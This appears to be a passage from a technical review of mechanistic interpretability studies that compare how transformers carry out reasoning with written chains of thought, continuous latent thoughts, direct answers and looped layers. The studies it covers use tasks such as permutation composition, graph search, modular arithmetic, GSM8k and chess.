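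Even four layers may be enough in principle to determine whether nodes in a graph are connected. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analysed a simplified transformer with L layers that can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, which is 81 for four layers. Training favours an algorithm that joins paths if the training graphs stay within this limit, but strengthens a shortcut that counts each node's links if too many exceed it. A direct model's reliance on such shortcuts can therefore depend on its training data as well as its method.

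Cheng and Zhang limit their conclusions to small models on one artificial task. They show that, on this task, models with similar accuracy on short problems can use different mechanisms. They do not show that written reasoning generally leads to heuristics or that latent reasoning generally leads to search.

### Two algorithms in models that answer directly

Written and direct reasoning can be studied more closely on word problems because the candidate algorithms are simpler. Li, Guo and Andreas found two algorithms in models that answer directly, which they call the associative and parity-associative algorithms. The associative algorithm works purely by combining results in pairs, and every position keeps its own running result. After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l permutations up to t, or of all of them if there are fewer.

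In the associative algorithm with eight permutations, the last position holds the product of permutations 7 and 8 after one layer, 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three. The researchers tested for this algorithm by changing the first permutation, then restoring the original hidden states from the start of the sequence up to some position. If the model uses the algorithm, restoring one position before the first layer is enough to recover the original answer. Recovering it takes two positions after one layer, four after two, and all eight after three, because each layer moves information about the first permutation closer to the end.

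Models that use the parity-associative algorithm compute the parity in early layers and store it separately from the rest of the result. When the original and changed sequences had the same parity, these models showed the same doubling pattern as the others. When the parities differed, restoring part of the sequence at intermediate layers gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the last position had already stored the parity of the changed sequence.

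Li and colleagues also used attention to distinguish the algorithms. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended clearly more to odd permutations than to even ones. In parity-associative models, the highest average scores were 90.1 per cent for three objects and 83.6 per cent for five. In associative models, no head scored above 5.9 per cent.

The models also made different errors on sequences that were too long for them. Parity-associative models could still get the parity right at lengths where they chose the wrong permutation, while associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. The difference was visible early in training, since parity-associative models learned the parity of whole sequences before they learned the exact permutations.

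### Automaton states in models that write their steps

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined models that write the running product after each element. They used the same three 60-element groups as the experiments on erased chains. Their main model had 12 layers and resembled GPT-2.

They first tested whether the model used the states it had written or worked only from the input. They divided each group's elements into subsets. In A5, for example, one subset contained the permutations that cycle three objects and another contained those that cycle five. Each training sequence used elements from only one subset, but the products in A5 could still be any of its 60 elements. The model then solved sequences that mixed the subsets. These should have been outside the training distribution for a model that had learned patterns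 in whole input sequences, but not for one that applied each element to the last state.

Activation patching showed that the feed-forward networks performed most of the computation. The first one processed the next input element, and those in late layers combined it with the previous state. The last network accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the score for the correct new state.

For A5, there are 3,600 pairs of a previous state and an input element, and exactly 60 of them lead to each new state. For each neuron (one unit in a feed-forward network), Zhang and colleagues found the 60 pairs for which it contributed most to the resulting state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of these pairs led there, compared with one expected by chance. They could assign 90.0 per cent of neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6 per cent in the layer before it and 38.7 per cent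 in the one before that. The threshold is lenient, and only 15.5 per cent of the neurons in the last layer matched a state perfectly.

They also compared the sets of active neurons for different inputs. The sets overlapped almost completely when two inputs led to the same state and hardly at all when they led to different states. A finite automaton requires this because its next step can depend on its current state but not on how it reached that state.

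The most direct evidence comes from changing the written states. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, but an error in the most recent state reduced accuracy on the next one to 0.017, about one in 60. This fits the automaton well, because applying the next element to a wrong state gives a wrong result. It also rules out that the model ignored its written steps and recomputed each product from the input.

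This behaviour changed when the researchers included such errors in the training data, and accuracy after a wrong state rose to 0.896. The model trained on these errors recovered the correct state from hidden vectors at the position before the error. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe could no longer find the correct next state. So the model still wrote one state after another, but it no longer relied only on the last written token to work out the next state.

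After the model was trained on chains with missing steps, probes could read the next three states at a single position, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the nearest state also removed the one after it, so the model was carrying out several steps in sequence within one forward pass.

These models failed on longer inputs even with a clear internal automaton. The version in this table had no positional encodings and was trained on inputs of up to 20 elements.

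| Number of elements | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences entirely correct (%) | 99 | 98.3 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 24 | 8.8 | 0 |

Failure on longer paths does not by itself show that Cheng and Zhang's written model used a heuristic, because a model can carry out a step-by-step procedure and still fail on inputs slightly longer than those it was trained on.

### Differences between methods and between runs

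Li and colleagues trained direct models to output the running product after every element, and Zhang and colleagues trained written models to do the same. The direct models learned to combine permutations in pairs, without being able to read back the products they had output. The written models could read the earlier products, and they learned to update the last state. The studies used different groups and models, but the algorithms probably differ because of the reasoning method, or at least because of how it was taught. Training gives the written model the correct previous state, so a single update is the easiest thing to learn.

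Runs of the direct method differed less, since both algorithms use pairwise composition, but which algorithm a model learned varied a great deal. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, using up to 12 different orderings of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they had not. Model size had little effect.

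The researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that otherwise favoured the associative one. Models without pretraining always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict text-like sequences of permutations, in which some permutations tended to occur together. Random sequences did not have this effect. Training on short sequences first did not consistently produce either algorithm, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

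Initial weights alone can have similar effects, as Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, keeping the order of the training data fixed. All the models sorted perfectly at that length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the rest almost always failed.

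Only the models that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists. Longer lists from the same range contain more numbers that are close together, and the single-layer solution handled these badly. On the task of finding the smallest number, however, the solutions that used one attention layer did better on longer lists. The complexity of a mechanism therefore does not reliably show whether the algorithm is better.

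This variation limits what we can conclude from one trained model per method. If GPT-2 training runs split evenly between two algorithms, two runs of the same method will use different algorithms about half the time. Cheng and Zhang's intervals for the circuit and transplant results measure variation between graphs, not between training runs. To attribute the search to latent reasoning, they would have to repeat the transplants in several independently trained models for each method and count how many use the search.

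## Studies of the mechanisms inside existing latent-reasoning models

Cheng and Zhang built their latent models for a single comparison. Other researchers have used probes, patching and controls to study models trained with established continuous-thought methods, mainly Coconut and CODI, and looped models pretrained on ordinary text.

CODI trains one model both as a teacher that writes out its steps and as a student that produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts before the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states just before the answer towards the teacher's, so the continuous thoughts have no targets of their own.

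### Intermediate results in CODI's thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model with six thoughts on a task whose intermediate results they knew. The state starts as the first input, s₁ = x₁, and each further input updates it:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁·xₜ + 1 (modulo 50).

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate state is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50.

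A logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which tokens that state makes most likely. On these two-hop problems, it gave the correct intermediate state an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six thoughts. Probes could not find the last input in the thoughts, because attention carried it directly from the prompt to the marker before the answer.

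In the patching test, Liang and Pan changed one input so that the model answered incorrectly, then restored the original hidden state at one position.

| Changed input | Position restored | Accuracy recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | Marker that opens the thoughts | 100 |
| x₂ | First thought | about 80 |
| x₂ | Second thought | about 70 |
| x₂ | Later thoughts | 0 |
| x₃ | Any thought | 0 |
| x₃ | Marker before the answer | 100 |

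Restoring the opening marker was enough to correct x₂, and probes could already decode the intermediate state at that marker. The model had therefore computed this state before its first continuous thought. The continuous thoughts kept the state available until the model combined it with the last input, so the feedback added no step to the calculation on two-hop problems.

On three-hop problems, both intermediate states appeared in the thoughts. With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two did. This was still true at 31 hops, whether the model had one thought or twenty, and with two to seven layers. The pattern remained when Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns student and teacher, but disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write its steps.

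### Calculations that forget their early inputs

A model can often solve long versions of this task without following every step. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most information about the previous state is lost. In the answer, the first input is multiplied by all the later inputs, so it has no effect if their product is a multiple of 50. With inputs spread evenly over 1 to 49, this happens in almost 99 per cent of 31-hop problems.

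Modulo a prime number such as 41, multiplying by a non-zero number is reversible, so no step loses information. In this setting, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate state could no longer be read from the thoughts. Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with a fixed set of functions on a finite set of states and varied how many of them were reversible. Kohli and colleagues found a similar effect in looped models, which stopped succeeding on very long questions once every relation was a permutation.

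Circuit complexity doesn't explain the models' failures when the modulus is prime. The maps "multiply by x and add 1" modulo a prime generate a solvable group, so a constant-depth counting method exists for them, as it does for three cups, but the models did not learn it. Because the models often failed the prime version, the absence of intermediate states is not evidence that they used a different, successful algorithm.

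### Search patterns without recurrence

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA as a breadth-first search because the model spread its probability over several categories and then narrowed it down. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on GPT-2 models with two controls. One was the pause-token version Hao and colleagues had also used. The other kept the feedback but drew examples from other training stages 30 per cent of the time.

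In Coconut, the probability on the correct path again rose after each thought and the spread shrank. The pause-token model showed the same pattern without any recurrence. The model with mixed stages had recurrence but showed the opposite pattern, with the probability on reachable categories starting high and falling with depth. The order of the training stages therefore affected the pattern more than recurrence did.

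A similar problem arose on GSM8k. Earlier work had found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts and compared them to notes on a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI. In every model, the t-th thought also matched the t-th step of the written solution much less closely for later steps.

Aswal and colleagues then measured how the thoughts change from one step to the next. On ProsQA, the best prediction of Coconut's next thought was a copy of the previous one. In the superposition construction, by contrast, each thought adds newly reached nodes until the search is complete. Small changes could still encode part of the search, and they did find that the thoughts changed more in the directions that most affect the loss. On GSM8k, the thoughts of both Coconut and CODI changed substantially between steps.

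### Removing the thoughts

To see whether the answers depend on the thoughts at all, Aswal and colleagues removed them at test time. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

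On ProsQA, neither Coconut nor CODI needed its latent thoughts to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same with GPT-2 and a Llama model of about a billion parameters, and also on PrOntoQA, a related logic task. When they cut the thoughts short, the latent models' answers almost never changed, whereas models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 per cent of those steps to give the same answer.

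The thoughts mattered much more on GSM8k, but as with the erased written chains, the drop may reflect a learned reliance on the thoughts rather than a need for them. The model trained with mixed stages improved without its thoughts, possibly because its training had preserved its ability to write out the steps instead.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided part of this difficulty by training each model on the same data to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On a version of GSM8k with more training problems, Coconut's latent mode was at most 0.9 points more accurate than its direct mode, while its written mode beat the latent one by 19.2 points with GPT-2 and 29.3 with Llama. CODI's latent mode was 5.9 points better than its direct mode with GPT-2 and 2.4 points worse with Llama. Training one model in three modes may have weakened the latent mode, but the latent thoughts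 seem to contribute much less to accuracy here than in the removal test.

Removal can also miss an influence, because a model may be able to reach the answer another way. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on a prompt with a different answer and copied in hidden states from its run on the original prompt. On ProsQA, copying the states at the thoughts recovered none of the original behaviour, while copying those at the prompt recovered most of it. On GSM8k, copying all the thoughts together had the strongest effect in Coconut and CODI, although copying a single thought had little effect.

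Aswal and colleagues also scaled up the directions in each thought that most affect the loss, by factors of up to 100. Large factors changed many of Coconut's answers on ProsQA, far more than scaling random directions did. They conclude that the thoughts' influence is a matter of degree. But such large changes push the hidden states far outside their normal range, so the result is better evidence that the thoughts can influence the answer than that they normally do.

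### Decoding a solution from the thoughts

On arithmetic problems, the thoughts are fairly easy to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten most probable tokens at each thought and searched backwards from the answer for a complete known solution, with every number appearing before the result it produces. For a problem about the total time someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus, Coconut's thoughts contained 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps in the solution.

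When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a known solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36 per cent of wrongly answered ones. It found solutions taken from other problems in only 2 to 8 per cent, so the method does not find a solution in just any set of tokens. Without the question's numbers, the rate fell to between 8 and 17 per cent for three of the four models, which stored results but not the numbers that went into them.

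In a second method, which does not require a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which calculation produced the number decoded from a thought, change one of the inputs in the question, and check whether the decoded number changes accordingly. With GPT-2 and Coconut, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67 per cent. This is better evidence than a match with a known solution, because it shows that the thoughts respond to the question as the calculation predicts. They still do not claim that the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer, because they changed the question and not the thoughts.

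They also caution that the thoughts may be readable because Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, make readability an explicit goal of training. Their model, LOTUS, places blank positions after the question, loops over them together, and learns to predict one token of the written solution at each position after the last loop. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8k, and the researchers could read most of the solution from the blank positions. The model was trained to produce this readable solution, and because the targets apply only after the last loop, the solution does not show the order in which the model computed its steps.

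### Replacing the thoughts of a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) replaced the continuous thoughts with other vectors instead of removing them. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, explains a chess position in five sections and then gives a move. Four continuous thoughts stand in for the first two sections, and the model was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions.

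| What fills the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| The average thought from 30 other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The average thought contains nothing specific to the current board, so the model does not need such information from its thoughts to play a legal move. Repeating the test on 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning gave the same result. The thoughts also hardly varied between boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A test that used only zeros would have suggested that the model does need board-specific information from its thoughts, but the model had never received such an input in training.

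The causal test is sound for this narrow claim, but it is weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the model still writes three sections of explanation between the thoughts and the move and can examine the board while writing them. Kshirsagar trained each model only once, and the moves matched a chess engine's first choice only 9 or 10 per cent of the time, which he estimates is about as often as random legal moves would. He reports that a latent-reasoning model called Switch lost 9.5 points on maths problems when random vectors of matching length replaced its hidden states, so their content may matter more in that case.

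### Huginn and the search for one step per loop

Coconut and CODI learn to use latent thoughts by training on written solutions, whereas Huginn-3.5B and Ouro learn to loop while pretraining on text. Huginn runs two layers once, loops the next four, and then runs two final layers, called the coda. The loop starts from random vectors and receives the output of the first two layers on every pass. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers and receives the input only at the start.

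Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for successive steps in Huginn with questions such as "(6 − 4) + 5". If the model computes the 2 in one loop and the 7 in a later one, the 2 should appear first through a lens. They instructed the model to answer immediately, ran 16 loops, and tracked the ranks of both numbers among all possible tokens at the last position. They analysed 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

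The final answer and the intermediate result both rose towards the top of the ranking in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples, the two switched order around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer. They found no clear phase in which the intermediate result came first.

More loops also improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8k only slightly when it had to answer without writing its steps. Accuracy rose from 3.11 per cent with four loops to 4.93 per cent with 32, and was 4.62 per cent with 256. When Huginn wrote its steps, it scored 24.87 per cent under strict marking of the answer's format and 38.13 per cent under more flexible marking.

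These results are good evidence that extra loops do not replace written steps in Huginn, but weaker evidence about how it solves the small problems. Four layers may be enough for both operations, so the model could complete them in a single loop, as Sesodia and colleagues' looped models sometimes covered several hops at once. It could also compute the 2 at the closing bracket, where the lens was not applied, and move it to the last position later. Huginn answered only 19 per cent of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been guesses made without an intermediate calculation.

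### Fixed points and repeated stages

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared Huginn and Ouro with a Llama model retrained to loop its middle layers and with Parcae, a looped model designed for stability. They ran each model on 256 GSM8k problems and measured how far the hidden states after each loop were from those after 128 loops.

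All the models except Ouro quickly approached a fixed point, where another loop leaves the hidden states unchanged. The states still change from layer to layer within a loop, but they go through the same cycle every time. This is because the first layer receives the same input in each loop, so every layer in the block gives the same output as before.

Supplying the input again at each loop helps the hidden state settle. With a single number, for example, the update x → 0.5x + 3 approaches 6 from any starting point because each loop halves the distance to 6, while x → x + 3 never settles. For vectors, a matrix takes the place of 0.5, and the linear part of the update settles only if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 in the retrained Llama model. This analysis does not apply directly to Huginn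 and Ouro, which also rescale their hidden states.

They next asked what each layer does within a loop. Their mixing score measures how widely attention spreads by dividing the entropy of the attention weights by the maximum possible entropy. Attention to a single token scores 0, an even spread over all available tokens scores 1, and an even split between two of four tokens scores 0.5. In an ordinary transformer, this score changes with depth in a characteristic way, as early and middle layers gather information and the last layers refine the next-token prediction.

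| Model | Input supplied at every loop | Approaches a fixed point | Each loop resembles a pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | no | no | Llama models |
| Huginn | yes | yes | no known ordinary model |
| Retrained Llama | yes | yes | the middle layers of the original Llama |
| Parcae | yes | yes | the same design trained with one loop |

So in three of the four models, each loop repeats the stages of an ordinary forward pass, or of its middle part. Ouro has no separate final layers to prepare the output, so its last looped layers do this. In the next loop, the early layers partly convert the hidden states back. In Huginn, probes for the answers to multiple-choice science questions became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off.

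Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae-style models with different spectral radii, using at most 16 loops. When the models ran for longer, the stages and the quality of text prediction stayed stable with a radius of 0.25 but deteriorated with a radius of 1. Ouro's stages also drifted at higher loop counts, and earlier evaluations found that its performance falls when it runs more loops than it was trained with.

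A model that gathers information, combines it and updates its prediction in every loop could be improving the same guess or completing a new step each time. Each layer's attention pattern was similar across loops, whereas a walk through a graph would require some head to attend to a different link at each step. But these comparisons averaged over all heads, which could hide a few whose attention changes. In a frontier like those on word problems, attention could even stay the same while the results it carries change. And once a model has reached its fixed point, further loops give no evidence of how it got there, as Zhang and colleagues showed for looped models on simpler tasks.

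### Steps that the reading methods could miss

A study may miss a model's intermediate steps because of the lens it uses to decode them. Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's states with both the logit lens and a coda lens, which first runs the states through the model's two final layers. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first looped layer, only the logit lens produced digits. Lu and colleagues therefore chose a suitable layer for each lens, but they acknowledge that latent steps could still be too subtle or too distributed for either lens to detect.

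Kshirsagar found an even larger difference between the two lenses on written chess explanations. At one layer, the logit lens almost never recovered the piece that the text was about to name. A Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a state at that layer affects the final layer, recovered it about 94 per cent of the time. The Jacobian lens recovered almost nothing coherent from the continuous thoughts, and this negative result is more convincing because the lens had worked on text from the same model.

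Researchers also use lenses to look for results that a single token can express. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic task, the inputs 3 and 4 combine into the rule "multiply by 12 and add 5". A model that combined its inputs in pairs would store rules like this one, and a search for the successive states would miss them. The failure on prime moduli counts against an exact pairwise method in their models, since such a method would work equally well for any modulus. Ruling it out directly would require probing for the combined rules too.

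Natural text makes the problem harder because it has no known correct intermediate state. Even in GSM8k, Dilgren and Wiegreffe had between one and ten valid solutions per problem, and a model could follow a solution they had not listed. Most sentences on a web page have no such list. Blayney and colleagues could therefore measure general properties, such as the spread of attention, but could not check whether a particular loop had completed a particular step.

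Interventions allow firmer conclusions if the task is suitable. On two-hop problems, patching supports the claim that CODI computes an intermediate state and uses it for the answer. On ProsQA, the removal tests show that Coconut is nearly as accurate without its thoughts, so its success there is not evidence that it uses the parallel search that Zhu and colleagues proved it could express. The model may still be able to learn that search when it has no easier way to solve the task. In Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck version, which could not access the prompt when it answered, the thoughts did advance through the graph.

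Neither study of Huginn and Ouro tested whether a particular intermediate result causes the answer. Lu and colleagues suggest trying activation patching next. Researchers would first need problems that the model can solve reliably without writing out its steps, and Huginn's low accuracy on three-number arithmetic suggests that these problems would have to be very short.
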